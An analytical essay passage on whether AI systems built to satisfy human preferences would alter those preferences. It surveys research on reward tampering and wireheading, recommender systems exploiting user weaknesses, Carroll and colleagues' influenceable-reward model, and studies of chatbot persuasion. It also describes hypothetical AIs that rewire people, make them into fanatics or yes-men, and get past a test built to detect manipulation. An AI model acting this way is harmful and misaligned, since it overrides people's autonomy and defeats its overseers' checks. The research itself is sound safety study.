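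Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the reasonable explanation is much longer than the ridiculous ones because it has to specify the extent of each bias. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and a full account of those people would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple theory of human rationality without finding one.

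This part of the argument is the weakest, and they label it a conjecture. A reasonable explanation is long, but it isn't necessarily longer than its rivals, which have to contain an enormously long program for human behaviour. If brains work by combining goals with flawed planning, the reasonable explanation could be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. An AI that strictly preferred the shortest program might then find it. But it would be only slightly shorter than an explanation that gets every one of the person's wishes backwards, and few people would want to rely on such a small difference.

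### Assumptions about values

People regularly work out what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational that nobody can derive from behaviour alone. They compare this to David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

Their example is a contestant at a spelling bee who has to spell "normative", says "N, O, A", swears, calls himself an idiot and blushes. Every human in the room knows that he wanted to spell the word correctly. An AI could infer this too if its designers told it to treat shame and regret as evidence that a person failed to get what he wanted. The designers would have to be careful, because an AI designed to minimise shame could do so by making people shameless. The AI that booked Ana the quiet cottage because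 she had always complained about noise relied on a similar assumption, that complaints reveal what matters to the person who makes them.

Looking inside the person's head would avoid the problem only if the observer could interpret what they found. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob has bet very confidently, but only one unlikely pair of cards would let him beat her. She calls. She may want his money and be playing the odds. Or she may want Bob himself, believe from his confidence that he has the winning cards, and call to flatter him with a big win. In this hand the two motives are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could read Alice's algorithm would know she wanted the money if it estimated Bob's hand from the cards and called when she was likely to win. But they would have to be sure that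 the part labelled "cards" really dealt with cards, and the parts of a brain have no labels. Steven Byrnes, in an exchange with Armstrong, guessed that even a perfect model of the brain would not help without a way to read preferences and biases from it.

Armstrong and Mindermann hope to build on the fact that people often agree about who is being irrational. This seems the right place to start, though people can agree and still be wrong, as B-19's treatment showed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values.

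### A definition of overriding

The division into planner and reward also lets Armstrong and Mindermann define what the heroin AI did wrong. In their model, the AI can either leave a person alone or pick any new reward function and turn the person into someone who pursues it perfectly. Their examples are drug injections and coercive brain surgery, which they call a form of human wireheading, and manipulative advertising, a much milder case.

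Suppose the AI turns Ana into someone who pursues only the chair. One explanation that fits all her behaviour is that she is rational throughout and has a "twisted" reward function, the compound preference from the heroin model, under which she wants her ordinary life if left alone and the chair if altered. Another is that she still wants what she always wanted, but her behaviour has not served it since the alteration. Under the second explanation, there is a large gap between what she does and what she wants, and they define overriding in terms of this gap. Given a planner and reward function that fit someone's behaviour, an action overrides the reward function if it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret, as measured by that function.

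The definition does what a desire theorist needed in Parfit's case, because it measures Ana's life in the chair by the wishes she had before. But it works only if it starts from the right reward function. If it starts from the twisted one, her regret in the chair is zero and, by this definition, nobody has overridden anything.

Knowing what overriding is does not stop an AI from doing it. Let ε be the probability the AI gives to the twisted reward function. If Ana is rational, leaving her alone is worth V, the most that her real wishes can yield. Altering her is worth

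ε × (value of the new goal) + (1 − ε) × (value of her altered life by her real wishes).

Suppose V is 10 and ε is 1 per cent. The AI picks a new goal so easy that it yields 100, while her life is still worth 9.5 by her real wishes. The sum is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4, which is more than 10, so the AI alters her. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an unlikely reward is worth pursuing because it is so large. The chair ruins her life by her real wishes, so the new goal would have to yield far more than 100 for the AI to choose it.

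The problem is worse if Ana is irrational. Suppose her mistakes mean that she gets only 7 of the possible 10 when the AI leaves her alone. The AI can then gain 3, without any wager, by rewiring her to pursue her own wishes perfectly. Under the definition, leaving her alone is wrong and rewiring her is not, because she has more regret if left alone and none if rewired. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this problem in a footnote, where they say that their formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

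Those two missing ideas are close to what premises 2 and 3 cover. An AI that corrected Ana's planning but kept her wishes would leave her with her own aims, which would be much less like extinction than the chair is. But the AI might still take away her ability to revise those aims if it never updated its estimate of what she wanted this year and made her pursue that for the rest of her life.

### Fanatics and yes-men

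Armstrong looked for a way to detect that an AI is manipulating people which doesn't depend on settling what they really want. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* starts with an AI told to satisfy human preferences, an instruction that amounts to "maximise u if the human agrees to u" for every possible goal u. Such an AI does best by getting people to agree to whichever goal is easiest for it to achieve, and will turn them into fanatics for that goal.

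Arbitrary details determine which goal is easiest. If the designers double the points for one goal, the AI may turn Ana into a different kind of fanatic. An AI that was honestly learning what Ana wants would not react like this, because what she wants doesn't depend on how the scoring rule is written. So the designers could test the AI with several scoring rules that ought to be equivalent. If Ana ends up devoted to her chair under one rule and to collecting stamps under another, the AI has been manipulating her.

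But the AI can pass this test by turning Ana into someone who agrees to anything it suggests. This helps the AI under almost any scoring rule, so Ana ends up the same each time and the test finds nothing wrong. Armstrong concluded that the idea fails because of this case.

The yes-man also complicates premise 2. Unlike a fanatic, who can never change her aims, a yes-man can change hers every five minutes, so in one sense her preferences are as open to revision as anyone's could be. But she no longer has any part in revising them, since every change comes from the AI. A defender of the extinction argument therefore has to say that people must be able to revise their aims *for themselves*. A test for whether human preferences are still changing would not detect this loss.

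### Learning people's weaknesses

If an AI needs to know how people go wrong before it can tell what they want, the obvious plan is to teach it about human irrationality. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn against this. They simulated a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000 and gets a point whenever the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to people's preferences, such as genre and story, and five that exploit their weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. If Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses, the probability that the user watches the whole video is

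e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²).

Users benefit only from the preferences. Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to them, compared with 0 for doing something else, so a badly matched video wastes their time.

On average across 150 simulated users, a system that knew everything about them got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos and left them worse off, at roughly −2.4. A system that chose the video each user would like best got them to finish only about 46 per cent, but left them better off, at about +3. Among the systems that tried to maximise viewing, one that began by knowing only people's preferences did the least harm, but became more harmful as it learnt their weaknesses. One that began by knowing only their weaknesses at first exploited these as much as it could, then became less harmful as it learnt what people liked. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for an AI to learn values directly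 than to learn biases first and deduce the values from behaviour.

Gorman and Armstrong made up the formulas that produce the exact figures, so the figures illustrate the danger without measuring it. The simulation also suggests that an AI's goal matters more than its knowledge, since the harmful systems all had the goal of getting views, while the helpful one had the goal of pleasing the user. The warning is most relevant while an AI is still in development, when its designers are adding normative assumptions one at a time and it already understands people well but does not yet share their values. Learning values directly isn't easy either, because the AI still needs assumptions to tell a value from a weakness. Gorman and Armstrong suggest that some of these assumptions could come from people's meta-preferences, such as a wish to be free of unconscious prejudice.

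### Learning from irrational people

The theorem rules out learning preferences with no assumptions, and researchers have since tried to find out how few assumptions are enough. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. An AI that assumed the student was rational might infer that the student wanted to lose sleep and be late. The researchers instead trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases plan routes across a grid. To get around the theorem, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the AI already knows what the person wants in some tasks. Learning the biases could work better than making a wrong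 assumption about them, but the network planned so imprecisely that its errors outweighed this benefit.

Irrationality can even help an AI learn what a person wants, if the AI knows what kind of irrationality it is. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan and colleagues, includes an example with two prizes near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever prize they prefer, so an observer learns nothing about their taste. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize they prefer, so the observer learns which one that is. Similarly, an AI that understood craving might learn things from Ana's attempts to quit smoking that it would never learn from someone who isn't tempted to smoke.

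In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a tiny error in an AI's model of a person can produce an enormous error in the reward it infers, if the person's biases fall on exactly the actions that the AI observes. But real biases probably don't line up so badly. Under a smoothness assumption, roughly that making an option more rewarding never turns a person against it, the expected error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model. A better model then guarantees a tighter limit on the error. Their experiments, which included people playing a moon-landing game, supported this more favorable result.

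In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out the conditions under which errors in the model stay harmless, and came to the gloomier conclusion that very mild errors can lead to very large mistakes about what a person wants. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume more to get their guarantee, including that the behaviour has a single best-fitting reward function. They also warn that a small mistake about someone's reward can have large effects in a new environment, and an AI that could alter people would be creating very new environments.

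Inverse reinforcement learning is still useful. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that learnt route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent. They still list among the field's basic challenges the problem that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Assuming that drivers are more or less rational does little harm in this case, because the worst outcome is a slow route and Google Maps cannot rewire drivers to prefer one.

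People's preferences are harder to infer when they are still learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that if an AI assumes only that a person's mistakes become negligible in the long run, it can learn which action the person likes best in each situation but nothing about how they rank the others. The AI could order Ana's usual coffee, but it wouldn't know what to bring her if the coffee had run out.

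Two papers disagree about whether people always have a preference for their ratings to reveal. Both concern reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) assumes that raters have true preferences that their biases can hide, and gives less weight to ratings that a bias has probably distorted. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings reflect no existing preference, because people invent an answer when asked. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

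Inconsistent raters may have real preferences that they express badly, so the figure does not prove that they had none. But if Ghafouri and colleagues are even partly right, the definition of overriding misses some cases. If a person wants nothing in particular, their reward function is zero and every action has zero regret, so an AI that gave them a passion for chairs would not count as overriding anything.

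## An AI that can shift the values it is meant to serve

Armstrong's AI forces heroin on people without intending to change them, because it assumes the craving they have once addicted was part of what they wanted all along. An AI that understood people better would know that its actions partly determine what they want, and it could take that into account when choosing what to do.

### A target the AI can move

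Suppose designers tell an AI to make the world as good as possible by human values, whatever those turn out to be. The AI starts with a rough idea of what people value and refines it by studying them. It finds that their values come from a mixture of genes and upbringing, and that parents, schools, religions and advertisers have always shaped them. The mutable values problem is that the AI's own actions shape these values too, so it can change the values it is meant to serve.

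According to a well-known argument, an intelligent AI would leave its own goals alone. A pacifist would refuse a pill that made her enjoy killing, because the result would be terrible by her current standards. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any intelligent system has a similar reason to preserve its goal, since it is more likely to achieve the goal if its future self still pursues it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument and found that an AI's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the AI anticipates the consequences of doing so and judges the future by its current goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar result, that an agent of the kind it describes will not choose to modify its own utility function.

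Neither result protects Ana. If the AI's goal is "Ana stays in cottage C", it gains nothing by changing what she wants. If the goal is "Ana gets what she wants", the AI can achieve it by changing what she wants, just as it can by improving the cottage. Changing her preferences leaves the AI's own goal unchanged. The AI has foreseen the consequences and judged them by its current goal, so it fully meets Everitt and colleagues' condition. But that condition is about AIs that modify themselves, so it doesn't rule out modifying Ana's preferences.

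The AI would probably give Ana simple wants. Her present ones are complicated, and the AI may have misunderstood them. Suppose serving them scores 10 if it has understood her and 2 if it hasn't, and it is 70 per cent sure that it has. The expected score is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. The AI has no such doubt about a want it installed itself. If satisfying the new want scores 9, after a deduction for installing it, the AI would have to be more than 87.5 per cent sure that it understood Ana to score higher by leaving her wants as they are. Simple wants also conflict less with other people's, since everybody can have a chair but only one winner can have cottage C this week.

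A clever AI would surely notice that nobody meant for it to change people's values, but it would act on what its designers meant only if its goal required it to. This goal requires it to satisfy whatever values people have. The AI could ask people after the change whether they were content with it, and they would sincerely say yes.

The AI could also shift people's values a little at a time, with the approval of everyone alive at each step, until people held values that would have horrified the first generation. Ana's twenty years of smoking followed the same pattern, since each cigarette seemed harmless.

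Some changes in preference are innocent. If the AI tells Ana that a motorway has opened beside cottage C and she now prefers B, she still wants quiet and has only learnt where to find it. The worry is about an AI that, because quiet is expensive, makes her stop caring about it.

### Operating on the person who gives the reward

Bill Hibbard, whose plan for an AI that produces happy faces easily went wrong, later described a more direct way for an AI to change the values it is meant to serve. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives the example of an AI that earns rewards by doing useful work for a human. The AI performs brain surgery on the human, and from then on it gets the reward whether it helps or not.

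The same thing can happen in a more sophisticated design. Hibbard considers an AI that predicts a possible future, asks a simulation of each person living in it to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1, and averages the ratings. The AI then acts to bring about the future with the highest average. People are part of the world the AI acts on, so it can raise the average by altering them.

Hibbard calls this another form of wireheading, but whether the human enjoys it depends on what the AI is rewarded for. If the reward is a spoken rating, the surgery only has to make the patient say "1". The AI would get the same reward whether the patient said it in misery or in bliss, so a hedonist would have good reason to object.

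Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule to stop an AI from tampering with the evidence it learns from. Their AI makes two predictions about any state s that an action might lead to. B(r | s) is the probability that it will *observe* reward r there. C(r | s) is the probability, given its beliefs about what the person values, that the state really *deserves* r. The AI may take an action only if

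B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state the action might produce.

Suppose the AI is about to leave Ana in a bare room, and it believes there is a 20 per cent chance that she would give this full marks. If it operates on her first, it can be almost certain of seeing full marks. The two predictions then differ, at about 100 and 20 per cent, so the rule forbids the operation. Everitt and Hutter prove that an AI restricted in this way has no incentive to tamper with its rewards, and the designers don't have to list the forbidden kinds of tampering in advance.

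The proof assumes one true utility function that stays fixed while the AI learns about it. That works well for chess, the paper's running example. But people's values change, and a model with only one true utility function cannot distinguish a real change in values from a corrupted signal.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learnt that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her. In that case, Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied.

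Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of an AI that acts step by step. An ordinary process has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add a set Θ of the person's possible "cognitive states", which include preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function,

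R_θ(s, a, s′),

which is how someone in state θ would score the step from s to s′ by action a. The AI's actions can change θ as well as s, according to the rule

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

An AI *influences* a person if the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. An objective *rewards influence* in a situation if every best course of action under that objective influences the person.

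In their simplest case, Bob has two cognitive states. At each step, the AI can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Natural Bob scores being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. Converted Bob scores seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over two steps, the scores depend on which Bob is judging.

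| Who judges each step | The AI does nothing twice | The AI shows the theories twice |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is when the step begins | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 + 10 = 20 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 − 100 = −200 |

If the final Bob judges every step, converting him is the best plan by a wide margin. If each Bob judges his own step, the AI leaves him alone over two steps but converts him over three, because doing nothing then scores 30 and converting him scores 100. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change from one to the other. An AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the long-run average reward after it is higher than the best average without it.

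Ana's chair meets this condition. Suppose the earlier figures for her are daily, so her ordinary life is worth 6 a day and the chair is worth −10 a day before the alteration and 10 a day after it. Altering her yields a lower total than leaving her alone on the first day, but a higher one from the sixth day on.

Bob's preferences are not irrational. Circular preferences like Ana's give an AI an extra reason to alter people, but if stronger preferences count for more, the AI can gain by altering even someone whose wishes it could have satisfied completely, as long as the altered person cares more. Irrationality therefore strengthens premise 1 but isn't required for it.

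Someone who favors the first row of the table might reply that natural Bob's −100 must be too small a penalty. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is that bad for him, his objection should grow with the number of steps he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues answer that converted Bob could then raise his own figures, natural Bob could raise his again, and so on without end.

### Eight objectives

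Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might reasonably choose.

| Objective | Who judges the AI's actions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Influence pays if the AI plans far enough ahead |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Influence can pay even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Early wishes get locked in, and influence can still pay |
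| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Influence can still pay |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Influence with immediate benefits can still pay |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designers consider correct | The designers may choose badly, and influence can still pay |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not change how they develop | Often the AI can do nothing |
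| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of the person, each of whom must find the AI at least as good as no AI | Often the AI can do nothing |

So the first six can reward influence the person would not want, and the last two mostly avoid this by making the AI very cautious. In Bob's case, the only policy that satisfies either of these two is to leave him alone.

The failure of initial reward is the most surprising, because judging everything by a person's original wishes seems safe. It is close to Hibbard's own remedy, in which simulations of present people rate the future. Carroll and colleagues test it on Derek, a character adapted from Parfit who most wants to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The AI can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate it. Because the AI judges the outcome by his original wishes, it changes what he wants so that he becomes a poet, and it keeps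 him one however miserable he is.

Making the AI short-sighted doesn't reliably help either. A news service that optimizes only for the next click will serve clickbait, even though this disillusions its readers and they enjoy the service less later. An AI that planned further ahead would avoid this mistake, and Carroll and colleagues mention clickbait as one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But planning further ahead also makes it worthwhile to convert Bob.

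Another example casts doubt on whether any formula could settle the matter. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. After it does so anyway, she is full of energy and glad of the nudges. Carroll and colleagues gave this case the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would approve of the trainer and condemn the AI that converts Bob, but an objective based only on the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. The difference may be that Diana would endorse the change on reflection, but whatever it is, somebody has to add it to the model.

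The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers, so they prove that each objective *can* fail but don't show how often it would. The model also assumes that the AI already knows every version of the person and how to produce each one. The model can't directly represent a preference about being influenced, such as the wish Ana presumably has that nobody tamper with her mind. Even so, the result extends premise 1 well beyond crude goals, because an AI can have a reason to alter people even when it knows exactly what they want and its designers have chosen a sensible-looking objective.

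### What chatbots do to people's opinions

Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots resembles the final-reward objective, because people rate an answer after reading it. An answer can then earn a high rating by influencing the reader, for instance through flattery, an air of authority or leaving something out. This resembles Hibbard's surgery in a very mild form, since it changes the reader's judgement instead of improving the answer. Experimenters have begun to measure how much chatbots can influence people.

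*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the AI moved people about 13 points towards the view it argued for. Ordinary people moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, 8.3.

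The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive the conversation was, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

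This is hard to classify as alteration, because the AI gave people plenty of reasons and information. Someone who changes their mind about a policy because of a true claim is in the same position as Ana when she hears about the motorway. If the claim is false, they have been misled, but they still have the aims they started with.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers measured behavior by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control conversation, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

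Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people from the fourth experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers found no detectable effect on how much they gave. Most of these people seem to have drifted back without any help. Shifting someone's opinion is also very different from replacing their desires. A person who has moved 13 points on a policy still has the same friends and ambitions, and can argue back the next day.

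However, they had talked to the AI only a few times, and an assistant that someone uses every day could keep trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with a chatbot they built. They let people get used to it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them ended with a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

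Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert effect was equivalent to 1 percentage point of support, too small to distinguish from zero, and the effect of the open conversation was equivalent to 21 points.

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage talk about the economy. But lack of opportunity can't be the whole explanation, because users whose earlier chats suggested more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations and were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys also gave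 no clear sign that the effect was building up. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably a weak argument.

The covert group were more likely than people who had used only the unmodified chatbot to think that their chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. An AI that depends on people continuing to use it therefore has some reason to limit its attempts to persuade them.

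These results are reassuring about a company's hidden instruction on one political topic, but less so about an AI with a goal that rewards changing people's values. Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions, although further training can make a model more persuasive. They also chose the topic in advance. An AI trying to make people easier to satisfy could look for whichever of their wants were easiest to change, and it would have no reason to start with their politics.

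Knowing its users well might help such an AI, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile significantly more persuasive, and a 2025 study that found only small effects from personalisation. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied habits instead of opinions. Every day for five days, 992 people asked language models for advice, and some of the models drew on earlier conversations or a survey the person had filled in. People with a personalised model differed from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information. This comes closer to dependence than a policy rating does, but five days is too short to tell whether a habit will last, and people can change how they ask for advice without changing what they want from life.

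For a chatbot that has to avoid suspicion, Velez and colleagues' results support Hal Finney's guess that persuasion has strong limits. But premise 1 does not require persuasion to work. An AI whose score depends on what people want would have the same reason to change those wants, whether by argument or by surgery.

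## Which preferences an AI should satisfy

An AI that satisfies people's preferences, and can also change those preferences, has a reason to give people preferences that are easy to satisfy. Designers might remove that reason by specifying which preferences count. Any rule they choose has to meet three conditions. An AI that follows it must not force Ana into the chair. The AI must also leave her free to give up smoking and to change her mind as she learns, because otherwise the designers could protect her simply by freezing her preferences. And the AI must be able to work out what the rule requires.

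### What Ana wants today

The simplest rule is for the AI to satisfy the preferences Ana has now. She values the chair at −10, so the AI does not put her in it, however much she would love it afterwards. The AI can learn a lot about her preferences by asking her, though it needs assumptions about which of her answers and habits to trust.

The rule handles learning badly. If the AI has recorded that Ana prefers cottage C, when she really cares about quiet, it will send her to C even after the motorway opens. Carroll and colleagues describe a worse case. Developers train a therapy chatbot on the current preferences of Charlie, who approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages them, although he would have come to question them himself. Updating the record from time to time may not help. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learnt his preferences,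 the AI keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and he wants more of the same whenever the developers ask again. The rule also doesn't settle what to do about Ana's smoking, since today she both wants a cigarette and wishes she didn't.

Designers could fix the AI's goal at the values humanity held just before superintelligent AI arrived, using the internet as evidence of those values. But people of the 2020s have hardly had to think about redesigning their children's temperaments or copying minds into computers, and their opinions on such things will look more naive every decade. Their prejudices would also become permanent. Averaging over everyone who has ever lived would make these problems worse, because only about one in fourteen of them is alive today and most of the others lived before modern science. Averaging over a moving period, such as the last hundred years, would only slow the drift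 in values.

Still, almost everyone wants some of their present values to last. If human values alternated between a thousand years of valuing freedom and a thousand years of valuing slavery and cruelty, few people today would tell an AI to serve each age's values in turn. But it is hard to say which present values should last.

### What she will want afterwards

A rule that counts the preferences Ana has after the AI has acted fails the first test, because she will love the chair. The rule does better on smoking, because former smokers are usually glad they stopped, and the AI can check its work by asking.

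An AI should not disregard hindsight, because people are often wrong about what they will like. It could predict what Ana would think of an unfamiliar cuisine after a few meals and ignore her present doubts. Its designers would then have to exclude experiences that damage a person's judgement, such as heroin. Only this exclusion would protect her from them, and it can't be based on hindsight, because an addict's hindsight may be unreliable.

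### What she would want if no AI had influenced her

An AI guided by human values can also change those values, so it should perhaps follow the values people would have had without it. This mostly rules out the chair, which Ana would never have come to want. Whether the AI may help her quit smoking depends on how strictly the designers apply the rule. Under a looser version, the AI serves the wishes she would have had anyway, so it can act on her wish to stop. Under a stricter version, it may not change how she develops at all, so it has to let her smoke if she would have gone on smoking without it.

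For a small intervention, researchers can use a control group to estimate what would have happened without it. The experiment on covert persuasion about basic income had one, but even its members spent twelve weeks talking to an unmodified chatbot. Once everyone uses AI, no control group is left. The designers could ask what people would value in a world that had banned AI, but such a world would be unusually cautious, and its values would reflect that. They could also imagine an AI that tries to influence nobody, but that is hardly possible, given that even chess programs have changed how people play chess and what they think of it.

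Finding values that no technology has influenced would mean going further back and asking what people would want if they had grown up as hunter-gatherers. Even that question has no single answer, because hunter-gatherer cultures differ greatly.

### The person who won't die this year

Meta-preferences look more promising. The AI can use Ana's wish not to want cigarettes to decide which of her desires should give way, and her presumed wish that nobody tamper with her mind rules out the chair. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting a person's reward function score the change from one cognitive state to another. In a made-up example, Ana might score becoming a non-smoker at 5 and becoming someone who wants only a chair at −1,000.

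The designers still have to decide which version of Ana sets the scores. If today's Ana sets them permanently, her meta-preferences can never improve. If later versions of Ana can reset them, the AI can alter her highest-order preferences first, as Zinke pointed out.

Meta-preferences can also leave a conflict between preferences unresolved. In a thought experiment from the AI alignment literature, a person never wants to die in the coming year but also does not want to live past a hundred. Both attitudes are common, but nobody can satisfy both forever, because someone who never dies in the coming year never dies. The person has a meta-preference that the two should eventually agree, but they never will if the AI does not intervene.

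The AI can prompt the person to reflect in a way that removes the wish to stop at a hundred, so that the person goes on living, or in a way that eventually removes the reluctance to die in the current year, so that the person is dead by a hundred. Both fulfil the meta-preference, and nothing in the person's preferences favours either, so the AI has to choose which preference gives way. Doing nothing also favours one of them, because each year the person will refuse to die and the reluctance will win by default.

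Ana's smoking involves the same kind of conflict. On any given day she doesn't want to quit, but she also doesn't want to smoke all her life. Almost everyone would say that her long-term preference should override the craving, because they know what cigarettes do and because Ana herself rejects the craving. The centenarian's reluctance to die, however, deserves at least as much respect as the plan it conflicts with.

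An AI can't settle which preferences to satisfy by always siding with reflection over instinct. Suppose a traveller likes to admire the view from balconies and has an instinctive fear of falling, which reason usually overrides. The fear is stronger at sunset, and also when a wooden balcony smells of rot too faintly for the traveller to notice. The AI should overrule the fear at sunset but heed it when the wood is rotten, because only the rot is dangerous. To tell these cases apart, it needs to know about rotten wood as well as about the traveller.

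### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes making these choices by people's own standards. In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is A but his *volition* is B, and that just handing him box A does not help him. Applied to everybody, this means an AI should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together", then act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, adds perfect self-knowledge and better self-control to these conditions, and recommends the target only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align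 an AI on something so complicated.

This definition fits Ana's smoking very well. She would stop if she had better self-control, and the definition includes learning. It also handles harmful wishes. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and believes he is doing it to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

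It is less certain whether the proposal rules out the chair. Yudkowsky measures an extrapolation's *distance* by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, and he trusts distant selves more when they forbid something than when they demand it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. That would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake. By this standard, if a very distant Ana came to approve of the chair, her approval would not easily justify putting today's Ana in it.

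But Yudkowsky thought the essay was out of date two days after writing it. Among other changes, he stopped insisting on these fixed rules about how much agreement an action needs. He came to see the extrapolation as a starting process for finding out what people want, including whether they want to replace the process itself, and he thought fixed rules might get in the way. If extrapolated humanity favoured chairs for all, the remaining safeguard would be a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can switch the AI off. He was unsure whether the design would need one. A judge from the present might also veto a good future, much as many Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000.

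The last test is the hardest. Human culture seems to be chaotic, which means that small differences grow. If a forecast begins with an error δ, the error after t years is roughly

δ · e^(t/τ),

where τ is the time in which an error becomes about 2.7 times as large. Suppose τ is ten years. To forecast a century further ahead with the same accuracy, the AI would need to know the starting conditions about 22,000 times as precisely. It would also have to foresee the discoveries that it and other AIs were going to make, and that could take as much computing as making them.

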